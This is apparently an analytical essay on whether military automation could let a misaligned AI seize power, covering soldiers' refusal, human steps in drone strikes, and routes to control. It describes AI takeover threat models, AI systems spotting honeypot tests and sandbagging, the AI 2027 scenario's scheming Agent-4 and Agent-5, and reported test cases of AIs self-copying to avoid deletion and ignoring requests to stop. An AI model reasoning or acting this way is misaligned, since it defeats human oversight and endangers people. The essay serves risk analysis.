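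In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience by telling volunteers to give a stranger what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 went to the highest setting. Two variations matter more for AI. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about one in five volunteers obeyed to the end. When the volunteer helped with the procedure but somebody else worked the switch, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

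Critics object that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, and none of them was a soldier under orders, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight. Still, the telephone result suggests that people are less likely to obey an authority that isn't physically present. The other result suggests that such an authority could make up for this by splitting a terrible task into small ones.

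### Open orders from a machine

If an AI system announced that it now commanded the army and ordered a brigade to surround parliament, soldiers would lack most of their usual reasons to obey. The system would hold no office and would not have the backing of an emperor or constitution. An officer who backs the winner of a human coup can hope to keep his rank, but it is hard to see what he could count on from a machine that might soon have no use for officers. Davidson describes American military personnel as very strongly opposed to breaking the law and confident that their colleagues feel the same. If so, each would expect the others to refuse, which would make refusal safer.

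The system could still bribe or threaten some soldiers. Coordination theory also implies that soldiers might give in if they believed the system had already won, whatever they thought of it. The system could more easily claim to have won if it had cut off electricity and silenced the government.

A more serious weakness is that refusing to help is different from resisting. In AXRP's interview, Davidson argues that a plotter who secretly controlled a tenth of a country's military AI systems could succeed if the other nine tenths did nothing in the confusion. The same could be true if soldiers only refused to help, because refusal deprives a hostile AI system of their labour but does not disarm machines that can work without them. While a military depends on people for most of its work, mass refusal would leave an openly hostile system with very little to fight with. Once machines had replaced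 many of those people, soldiers would have to fight the system to stop it.

### Orders in a commander's name

A misaligned system would have strong reason to hide its involvement. It could disguise who was giving an order or what the order was for, and human plotters have done both.

In Sierra Leone in 1992, soldiers left the front and headed for the capital in what they thought was a mutiny. Schiel and colleagues recount interviews with participants indicating that the enlisted men were willing to disobey but did not intend to seize power. Their officers had presented the plan as a mutiny to get them to come along, and it became a coup.

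The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 used an existing emergency plan, Valkyrie, to issue orders through the normal chain of command. Major Otto Ernst Remer believed Hitler was dead and followed orders to seal off Berlin's government quarter, thinking he was protecting the state. Propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels then put Remer through to Hitler by telephone. Remer recognised the voice and turned his battalion against the plotters.

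Remer was right to check the order with the highest authority he could reach, and he relied on a voice over the phone to do so. AI systems can now imitate voices, so the same check could confirm a false order. Authentication codes would protect better against impostors, but they do not help if a real commander approves a harmful order because an AI system's summary made it look routine. In a similar way, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report.

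Involving many people gives less protection than it seems to. If 50 soldiers receive parts of a disguised order, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of noticing something wrong, the chance that nobody notices is about 8 per cent (0.95^50). But if all 50 rely on the same false report, they may all be fooled together, and that chance could be as high as 95 per cent. Anyone who did notice would also have to convince the others, perhaps over a network that the AI system controlled.

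Disguising an order's source or purpose also has limits. Soldiers may close a bridge without question if they are told it is for an exercise, but an order to shoot lawmakers will raise questions no matter who seems to have signed it. Deception is hard to keep up because people carry phones and talk to their families, and the Valkyrie deception lasted only a few hours. A takeover has to be irreversible, so the AI system would have to maintain the deception until exposure no longer mattered, or have enough force to do without people's consent by the time it was exposed.

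Refusal would probably be a strong protection against an open takeover that still needed large numbers of soldiers, though what happened in Beijing shows that it could fail. It would be weak against the early stages of a disguised takeover, when the orders look ordinary, and would become stronger as the orders grew more violent or harder to explain. The second premise is true of orders that soldiers recognise as hostile. If soldiers don't recognise the orders as hostile at first, they can help prevent the takeover only if they find out while the system still needs them.

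## Which human steps automation removes and which remain

The third premise is that military automation removes the people who could refuse. A simple way to test this is to follow one drone strike from the order to the repair shop and ask, at each step, what would happen if the person there did nothing.

If a strike can't go ahead unless a person does something, that person *must act*, and the step is a human bottleneck. If the strike will go ahead unless the person halts it, the person *may veto*. Someone who learns of the strike but can't halt it is only *informed*. An army can turn a pilot who must act into a supervisor who may veto, and later into someone who is only informed, without cutting any jobs.

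### One strike, from order to repair

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, lists what US Army aviators need before they fly a medium-sized drone: an approved flight schedule, a risk assessment, a mission brief, maintenance inspections and preflight checks. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, thinks AI could speed up any of these steps, and crews of small, cheap drones can skip many of them.

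If the drone is armed, a commander must also clear it to fire. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for this in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Pentagon policy requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase Steckler considers deliberately vague. A commander could meet this requirement by approving every target, and perhaps also by approving strikes across a whole area for an afternoon.

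Somebody then has to fit the warhead, connect the battery and launch the drone. Some of the larger drones in Ukraine take off from catapults, which are scarce and break after about twenty launches.

Machines have taken over more of guidance than of any other step. In combat, Ukrainian software can recognise a target from about a kilometre away on average, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Once the pilot has picked a target, the drone can fly the last stretch by itself. This has raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit often needs one or two drones for a job that used to take eight or nine.

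Operators can override the software while they have a connection, but the software is most useful when jamming has cut that connection. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes drones that steer themselves to a precise hit after the operator has lost contact. By then the operator can no longer stop the strike and may not be told about it.

People still choose nearly all the targets. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, found that operators in Ukraine kept control of lethal decisions. There are at least two reported exceptions. In one, an autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainians in July 2026, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia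 had inflicted with no human in the loop.

The other case is older but less certain. In mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, Ukrainian forces reportedly launched ten drones that cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without a human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. People still launched the drones, and human-piloted drones later flew over the area to see what the first ten had hit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

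The table compares that test with more common kinds of strike.

| Step | Ordinary piloted drone | Drone with AI guidance | Reported 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the mission | Must act | Must act | Must act |
| Choose the target | Must act | Must act | Nobody |
| Launch | Must act | Must act | Must act |
| Steer the final approach | Must act | May veto while the link lasts | Nobody |
| Check the result | Must act | Must act | Must act |
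| Ready the next drone | Must act | Must act | Must act |

If the test happened as described, it removed people from two of the six steps. In those two steps, somebody sees who is about to die, and soldiers seem most likely to refuse when the harm is in front of them. The people who remain in a strike like the one at Chasiv Yar assist with the killing rather than carry it out, like the Milgram volunteers who nearly all obeyed when somebody else worked the switch. Counting the remaining steps may therefore overstate how much protection they give.

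### A veto that exists on paper

Armed forces often promise to keep a "human in the loop". Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that this promise creates a false sense of security because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when the evidence contradicts it.

Relying on a machine is often sensible, and Kahn uses carrier takeoffs to show that direct human control is sometimes undesirable. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier by catapult, its pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. The example also shows why automation bias is hard to train away, since the same pilots must trust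 one computer completely and doubt another.

Patriot missile crews in 2003 could veto an attack but could not use that veto well. On 23 March a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Ten days later Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter.

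The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire. But they had very little time and little information with which to question the computer's judgement, and if the computer was right, waiting might have killed them. Commanders did stop Patriot later by taking it out of use, but they did not have to decide within a minute. A misaligned system that needed human approval would therefore be more likely to get it by asking in an emergency.

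An AI system could also request human approval so often that reviewers have little time for each decision. Steckler cites an official's estimate that the Maven Smart System can now help process 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than a hundred before AI. If ten reviewers divided 5,000 targets over a twelve-hour shift, each would have less than a minute and a half per target.

### The arithmetic of refusal

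Suppose a hostile order has to pass through *n* people who must act, and each of them refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The order goes through with probability

P = (1 − p)^n.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.3. With four people, P is 0.7^4, or about 0.24. With one person it is 0.70, and with none it is 1. Replacing the first of the four people raises P by about 10 percentage points, while replacing the last raises it by 30. An army could therefore automate for years with modest effects on this risk and then increase it sharply by replacing the last person.

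Now suppose the army keeps all four people but gives them vetoes. Each still refuses 30 per cent of the hostile orders they examine properly, but they are busy and examine only one in ten. Each person's chance of stopping a hostile order falls to 3 per cent, and P rises to 0.97^4, or about 0.89, even though the number of humans in the loop has not changed.

Refusals are also unlikely to be independent, because the four people may share a commander, a moral code or a false report. In the extreme case, either all four refuse or all four comply. Four people then provide no more protection than one, so P is 0.70, and automating three of the four steps would not change P.

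A milder case is probably more realistic. Say half of the hostile orders look plainly wrong, and each person refuses those with probability 0.55. The other half look routine, and each person refuses those with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of getting past all four people is now

(0.45^4 + 0.95^4) / 2,

or about 0.43. A misaligned system would not have to send a mixture, however. If it sent only routine-looking orders, 81 per cent of them would get through.

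Correlation matters even more across a whole army. Suppose an army has a thousand drone teams, each team needs four people to act, and each person has a 70 per cent chance of complying. If refusals are independent, about 240 teams will carry out the order, and the other 760 will be available to fight them. If everyone in the army decides the same way, there is a 70 per cent chance that all the teams comply and a 30 per cent chance that none do. The second situation is far more dangerous when a takeover requires overwhelming force, even though it also gives people a chance of stopping the takeover completely.

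### Evidence that automation is slow

If armed forces take decades to replace the remaining people, governments will have time to notice the problem. Steckler's study suggests that the US military, at least, will not replace them quickly. He groups the obstacles into eight categories: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight.

His best example is the Replicator programme. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000. The members of the committee that chose them were uniformed officers who may have lacked the technical expertise. One office managed the aircraft and another managed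 its munition.

Other obstacles to military automation are closer to the battlefield. The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of a US warship delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler also mentions that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

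One exception is LUCAS, a cheap attack drone. SpektreWorks won a contract for it in summer 2025, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The Pentagon has also cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent. This might speed up deliveries, but Steckler expects soldiers to avoid weapons they don't trust.

Most of these obstacles delay the arrival of machines, but oversight consists of the people whose refusal is supposed to protect everyone else. Steckler finds it hard to imagine that commanders will soon lose their authority to approve the use of force, or that the military will stop relying on ordinary soldiers to monitor, maintain and deploy its machines. He allows that a much larger and faster war could change this. Such a war would also remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but not the shortage of batteries, rare earths and basic chips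 that the United States gets from China.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) argues that a technology that successfully replaces something usually increases the need for other things, as the car did for roads and repair shops. AI makes prediction easier, where prediction broadly means filling in missing information. This raises the value of good data and of *judgment*, by which Lindsay means deciding which outcomes are worth having. Companies can supply both because laws, standards and shared expectations keep their world fairly orderly. Militaries have more trouble doing so because war is rare, changes quickly and involves enemies who are trying to confuse them.

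Lindsay concludes that fully autonomous robot armies "may be simply impossible". The conclusion draws on an argument that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas pointed out that military software becomes reliable only because people keep fixing it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile defence system would have had to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

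Part of this argument is weaker when applied to a misaligned system than to an ambitious general. Armies need human judgment because people disagree about what a war is for and which targets are legitimate. A misaligned system would already have a goal and would not need a cabinet or a court to agree with it. It would still lack data, since nobody has much experience of fighting an entire human society, and its machines would still need repairs. But it would not have to be good at war in general, because surprising an army whose machines it already controlled might be enough.

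Lindsay also expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of an armed force, such as logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. That is only partly reassuring, because automated logistics would remove some of the people who could stop a force by refusing to supply it.

### Jamming and competition

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an army can give up a human step when keeping it means losing battles. Radio jamming can cut the link between a pilot and a drone, but a drone that doesn't need the pilot can keep operating without the link. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By July 2026, according to Axe, AI guidance was common on short-range drones and had spread to drones that strike supply convoys about 150 miles behind the front.

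Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands in place of a radio signal. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. For now, the Guard has mostly countered jamming while keeping the pilot.

The cable does not solve the shortage of pilots. A Ukrainian source quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says that autonomous weapons could let one operator control strikes on several targets at once, which would be a considerable advantage for an army short of people. CNAS describes a similar pressure on defenders. A large autonomous swarm would overwhelm human defenders, so they would have to hand more decisions to machines, and the people supervising those machines would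 have to trust decisions they could no longer follow.

An article in Small Wars Journal raises the concern that commanders in a hard war would start to see removing humans as a practical necessity well before any policy allowed it. That seems plausible for guidance and, later, for choosing targets, where a delay of seconds can mean losing the drone. It is less plausible for planning a mission or approving a campaign, because people can do that work in meetings that jamming doesn't affect. Competition creates the most pressure to automate the steps closest to the enemy and much less pressure to automate the others.

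The evidence that the American military is slow is compatible with the evidence that Ukraine's is fast, because Ukraine is fighting for its survival and the large military Steckler describes has not had to. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a system fails, "we simply stop using it."

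### How many people an unmanned force needs

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines from a distance.

Ukraine's drones struck more than 800,000 targets in 2025, according to Osborne in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. Steckler reports that the country trained over 50,000 drone pilots that year and was still recruiting. Better software can reduce the skill each pilot needs. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use a drone's autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That makes pilots easier to replace, so one pilot's refusal does less to stop an operation, even though a pilot must still act.

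An aircraft with no crew on board can still depend on many people on the ground. The US Air Force once estimated that it took about 168 people to keep a single Predator, a large surveillance and attack drone, in the air for 24 hours. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 per mission, but its missions last only a few hours, so the Predator may have needed fewer people per hour of flight. Some of the Predator's ground staff analysed its video, and AI is taking over much of that work. Fuelling, arming and repairing the aircraft are harder to automate.

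Arguments about killer robots seldom mention the support work that people still do, so it is easy to overlook. Steckler reports that engineers in Ukraine spend hours making new AI software work with drones that differ from one workshop to the next. The US military does not yet have the system that large drone fleets would need for storing and moving huge numbers of batteries in harsh conditions. An executive at a company that builds uncrewed ships asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into an engine's air intake. The crew of an ordinary ship would clean it out and make repairs, but it is less obvious how this would be done on an uncrewed ship.

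The brigade in the earlier example could keep fighting if its support staff readied 150 drones a day. If one technician can ready ten a day (another invented figure), that takes 15 technicians. The brigade would depend on them, since its drones would stop flying soon after they walked out. But 15 people are few enough for a misaligned system to bribe, threaten or replace, and far fewer than the soldiers it would need for an ordinary army.

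Technicians' refusal would also come late. They could not recall drones that were already armed and waiting, so they could limit a long campaign but not prevent a first strike. They would have little reason to refuse in time because, unlike a pilot who sees the target, a technician changing a battery cannot tell from the task whether the drone is going to an exercise or to attack parliament.

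## How a misaligned system could come to control an automated force

An army with no human bottlenecks would still be useless to a misaligned system that could not command it. Forethought describes four routes by which a person might gain command of enough machines to seize a state:

- In a *flawed command structure*, the army's machines obey one person even when the orders are illegal.
- *Secret loyalties* lead machines to obey somebody outside the chain of command.
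- *Hacking* lets an attacker disable some of the army's machines and take over others.
- A *secret build-out* produces a new force before anybody can stop it.

Of these routes, only the secret build-out could work against an army that had not automated. Forethought wrote about human plotters. Some of the routes would be easier for a misaligned system acting for itself than for those plotters, and others would be harder.

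### Flawed command structures

Forethought imagines military officials buying robot soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders, perhaps including ones that help him stage a coup.

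This would be hard to fix even without the rush. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. To help prevent a coup, a robot would have to refuse some orders even when a general insisted they were legal, and generals may not want to buy such a robot.

If military robots obey only the head of state, a misaligned system would have to mislead him with bad advice or impersonate him to control them. Either should be easier than deceiving an ordinary army, because the system would only have to deceive one person or get past the robots' identity check. When Major Remer received the order to seal off Berlin's government quarter in 1944, he and every soldier under him had a chance to doubt it.

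But this would give the system control only while the deception lasted. Once the head of state realised what was happening, he could countermand the orders, and the robots would obey him. To make its control irreversible, the system would have to change whom the robots obey, or keep him deceived until it no longer needed him.

Robots that judge for themselves which orders are lawful would be harder for a president to misuse, but if the system making that judgment is misaligned, the army has given it permission to disobey. Forethought also suggests dividing control among several officers, which would not have this drawback.

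### Secret loyalties and goals that nobody inserted

Forethought thinks the person most likely to give AI systems secret loyalties is the chief executive of an AI company who has replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems. He would tell these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the armed forces would deploy one of them. This would be very difficult today. Developers can already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception is basic and easy to discover, and the training takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice.

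*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes how a system could acquire a hidden goal by accident, without a human conspirator. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a system called Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and only a small part of the training rewards honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process can't distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest. Agent-4 ends up with whatever goals earned the best scores, including gaining knowledge and influence and avoiding shutdown, and with almost no concern for people.

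An accidental goal leaves much less evidence than a conspiracy does. There are no incriminating messages from executives to leak and no crime for an engineer to report, and an audit for tampering will find none. But while a plotter can give every product the same clear loyalty, an accidental goal may be muddled and differ between systems. It might also cause minor misbehavior long before the system could do anything serious.

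The goal would also have to arise in a system sophisticated enough to have one. Software that recognises tanks has no understanding of power over people, so a hidden goal is much more likely in the large general models that plan and advise than in the drones.

### Why such a system might pass military tests

Armed forces test the systems they buy, so this route fails if the tests reveal a system's hidden goal. Forethought gives two reasons why they might not. One AI developer could be so far ahead that it supplies most military AI and is the only organisation able to vet it. And if the developer's internal AI systems were already compromised, they could work hard to help their successors pass the tests.

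In the story *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tests its AI system Agent-4 with *honeypots*, staged situations in which a system appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. They are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well. But when researchers disrupt copies of Agent-4 with random noise, the copies improve at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing it badly. Tools that read its internal activity also raise alarms, though they are known to raise false ones. With a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives decides that this evidence isn't enough to stop using Agent-4, and votes 6–4 to continue.

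Some simple algebra shows what honeypots can achieve. Suppose testers stage *N* fake opportunities to seize control for every real one, and the system can't tell them apart. Let *G* be what it gains from a real opportunity, assuming that the attempt succeeds, and *L* what it loses if the testers catch it. Trying is worthwhile on average only if

G > N × L.

With 99 fake opportunities for each real one, trying is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than 99 times the loss from getting caught. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose and might try anyway, but it would probably choose a fake opportunity and get caught.

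The protection largely disappears if the system can spot a difference between real and fake opportunities. If it notices a detail that is 50 times as common in real ones, the condition becomes G > N × L / 50, so success has to be worth only about twice what the system would lose by getting caught.

Armies may be better than software companies at testing AI systems, since they already run long and realistic exercises. But they would struggle to simulate the situation that matters most, in which they have already given AI control of most of their weapons. A system might even pass every test without pretending, if it never considered seizing power until it was able to.

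Good test results can also increase the danger by encouraging deployment. In the *AI 2027* summary, the US government deploys OpenBrain's AI aggressively throughout the military, partly because it performs well on tests.

### Scheming as an insider threat

In a March 2026 CNAS article on scheming as an insider threat, the defence analyst Paul Scharre gives further examples from tests, in which AI systems have deleted and manipulated files and tried to make secret copies of themselves to avoid deletion. He argues that armed forces will need new ways of evaluating and monitoring AI.

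Armies screen people for disloyalty by examining their debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, but these checks would reveal little about an AI system. Copies of a model could also fill thousands of posts at once, while a human spy usually holds one. However, an army can test an AI system in ways it can't test a person, such as by erasing its memory and repeating an interview with one detail changed.

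Scharre's evidence comes from tests, so it shows that AI systems can behave this way, but not how often they would do so in a headquarters. Ordinary faults could make real scheming hard to spot, because an officer who had seen many accidental failures might not recognise a deliberate one. Scharre warns that an AI system might feed analysts information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy, simply because it is biased. He also describes an AI agent that rapidly deleted a safety researcher's inbox, ignored her requests to stop and later apologised.

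### Hacking

According to Forethought, military systems are not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. Once they are, a plotter would need to be far better at hacking than the defenders. In Forethought's example, a president keeps the best hacking AI for himself and a few senior officials. He uses it to disable some of the army's machines, then imposes martial law with the rest.

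A misaligned system that was an expert hacker would not have to tell any officials about its plan. It would still need a lead over the defenders, because if several companies had comparable systems, the army could use one of them to find and fix the weaknesses first. An attack would also expose the system, so if it captured too few weapons, it would have started a war it was likely to lose.

The system might have a better chance of gaining control if the army asked it to defend the network. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity because it is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese spies. An army might do the same for similar reasons. Forethought recommends using powerful AI to strengthen military networks while several people closely monitor it.

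Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) why Agent-4 doesn't escape and attack from outside. An escaped system might get caught, and it couldn't take over many AI chips unnoticed. It would also soon fall behind the systems that companies were still improving. If it stays, it can gain influence over the company and then the government. Lifland thinks escape makes the most sense for a system that can't control its successor's goals and so expects to lose either way.

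### Secret build-out

Building an army normally takes many people and a long time, so governments notice. Forethought thinks AI could make it faster and easier to hide. It describes a scenario in which a company automates all its own work, raises trillions of dollars and fills new factories with versatile robots. When the government moves to split up what it sees as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones and uses the drones against military and government leaders.

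In that example, only the drones are secret. A misaligned system could also have a factory built openly for commercial reasons and hide only what it planned to make there. Unlike the chief executive, it could not legally own the factory, so it would need people to buy the land and sign the contracts, though they would not have to know the plan.

A force that stayed hidden from the beginning would probably grow too slowly. *AI 2027* suggests that an autonomous robot economy might at first double in about a year. At that rate, a hidden workshop with 1,000 robots would need ten years to reach a million. In the scenario, production reaches a million new robots a month much sooner because governments waive regulations, investors spend trillions and people come to work in the new factories, and nobody could keep activity on that scale secret.

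Since this route doesn't require military automation, it does little to support the third premise. It belongs with the civilian routes to power.

### Are coups and takeovers alike?

Forethought argues in the announcement of its report that AI-enabled coups and AI takeover have "pretty similar threat models". In both, people develop superhuman AI, which then seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. Forethought adds that the detailed routes to power are mostly the same, and that many of the same precautions would help against both, such as auditing AI systems for hidden aims.

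AI takeover most resembles human takeover in the case of secret loyalties, because a system could secretly serve a goal instead of a person. Flawed command structures are the least similar case because they mainly help people who already hold office.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that an AI takeover requires AI that doesn't do what its users want, while someone plotting a coup needs AI that reliably does what he wants. The paper argues that many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although some methods could in principle avoid this. An army that made its robots more obedient might therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but increase the risk of a coup.

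Readers of the announcement objected that a human coup might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race that makes developers careless. Suppose a human takeover destroys a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it. A coup that ruled out any later AI takeover would then be the lesser evil if the chance of an AI takeover without it were above 10 per cent.

But a coup might not rule it out. If AI systems still had a chance *q* of taking over afterwards, the expected loss would be

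0.1 + 0.9q.

With *q* at 0.3, this comes to 0.37, so the coup would be the lesser evil only if the chance of AI takeover without it was above 37 per cent. *q* could well be high, because a plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power for him and can't easily have people check them, since most people would oppose the coup.

One commenter argued that if the systems hand power to a human ruler, they are probably aligned. Another replied that misaligned systems might keep him in place for as long as he was useful to them. This seems right, and a human ruler would help the systems command soldiers, who have little reason to obey a machine that holds no office but might obey a president who doesn't know he is a figurehead.

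### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, which its authors considered more likely, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 after the committee's vote. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Secret loyalties spread the same way in Forethought's account, but there a chief executive is behind them. The rest of the "race" ending takes place over about two and a half years.

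| Date in the story | What happens | Role of military systems |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Military leaders and senior officials start consulting Agent-5, many of them for hours a day | None beyond advice |
| 2028 | Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and commanders speed up its deployment despite their discomfort at taking people out of the loop | Agent-5 spreads through the armed forces and the arms industry |
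| 2028 | AI manages special economic zones that make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Some of the output is weapons, but most of it is more factories |
| 2029 | The United States and China end their arms race and replace their AI systems with a joint successor, which is secretly a bargain between two misaligned systems | Both countries have built swarms of drones and new missiles |
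| Mid-2030 | The successor kills most people with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors | Drones finish the attack |

The scenario "AI 2027" describes an AI, Agent-5, that might be able to launch an open coup in late 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it first makes itself indispensable. It doesn't need to hack the US military because commanders install it themselves. Meanwhile, China's AI gives its leaders the same warnings that Agent-5 gives US leaders.

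Military automation matters most in 2028, when fear of the rival's weapons gets Agent-5 into the armed forces and helps it obtain factories. The final attack depends mainly on biological weapons, and it isn't clear that the drones that kill the survivors are military. Lifland also said on the AXRP podcast that the point of no return came in late 2027, before most of the military deployment. If so, military automation is more a result of the AI's power than its source, and the scenario supports the case against military automation less than its drone swarms might suggest.

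The scenario better supports the first premise, that a system needs physical means. According to Lifland, the AI waits until 2030 mainly to be sure that its industrial base can survive without people. He is less confident that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, and puts the chance at under 50 per cent because keeping people alive would take few of its resources.

The speed of the military deployment is hard to believe given that the Pentagon's recent Replicator programme took two years to deliver a few hundred drones. Fear of imminent defeat could speed up deployment, as it has in Ukraine. The story also assumes that one company is well ahead of its rivals, but Lifland now expects a closer race. In a closer race, a rival's aligned system might expose Agent-5, though several misaligned systems might also cooperate.

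### How the authors have revised their dates

When the AI 2027 scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

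Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A much larger change followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

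Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasts are for research and office work, however, and robot factories and military procurement may speed up less.

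## Air gaps and classified networks as barriers

A common objection to the takeover argument is that tanks and missiles aren't on the internet, so an AI system on the internet can't reach them, however good it is at hacking. The argument's fourth premise is that this separation won't keep a misaligned system from the weapons. The objection is serious if the AI system starts outside the military's networks, but much weaker if the military has installed the system itself.

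### Kinds of separation

A system behind an *air gap* has no network connection to the outside, but people can still carry data across the gap, for example on a disk, a laptop or a replacement part.

A *classified network* is one that a government has approved for secret information. SIPRNet, which the US military uses for information up to the Secret level, links bases and headquarters around the world. People often call such networks air-gapped, which is roughly true in relation to the internet. Internally, they are about as connected as any big company's network, so an intruder who gets into one office may be able to move on to many others.

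A *one-way link*, or data diode, is hardware that passes data in a single direction. A power station can use one to send readings to its engineers while blocking incoming commands. An intelligence agency can install one the other way round, to bring in news and weather reports without letting secrets out. A harmful file could still enter the agency's network this way, but it couldn't send anything back through the link.

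According to the argument from separation, an AI system on the internet can't command weapons, because it can send instructions only to machines it has some connection to, and neither weapons nor the networks that carry orders to them are connected to the internet.

The first step is sound if a disk that someone carries across the gap counts as a connection. The second depends on armed forces maintaining thousands of barriers over decades while constantly moving maps, orders and software updates across them. The conclusion covers only an AI system outside the network. If the military has installed the model on its own network, the model and the weapons are on the same side of the barrier.

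### Breaches of separated networks

In 2008, malicious code got into US military networks from a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that it spread undetected on both unclassified and classified systems, ready to send data to servers under foreign control. He called it the most significant breach of US military computers to date. The clean-up reportedly took about 14 months. There is no public evidence that the breach gave anyone control of a weapon.

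Stuxnet crossed an air gap to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, whose control computers had no internet connection. Its makers, widely thought to be the United States and Israel, could not count on controlling it once it was inside, so they had to build in beforehand whatever it would need, including detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery.

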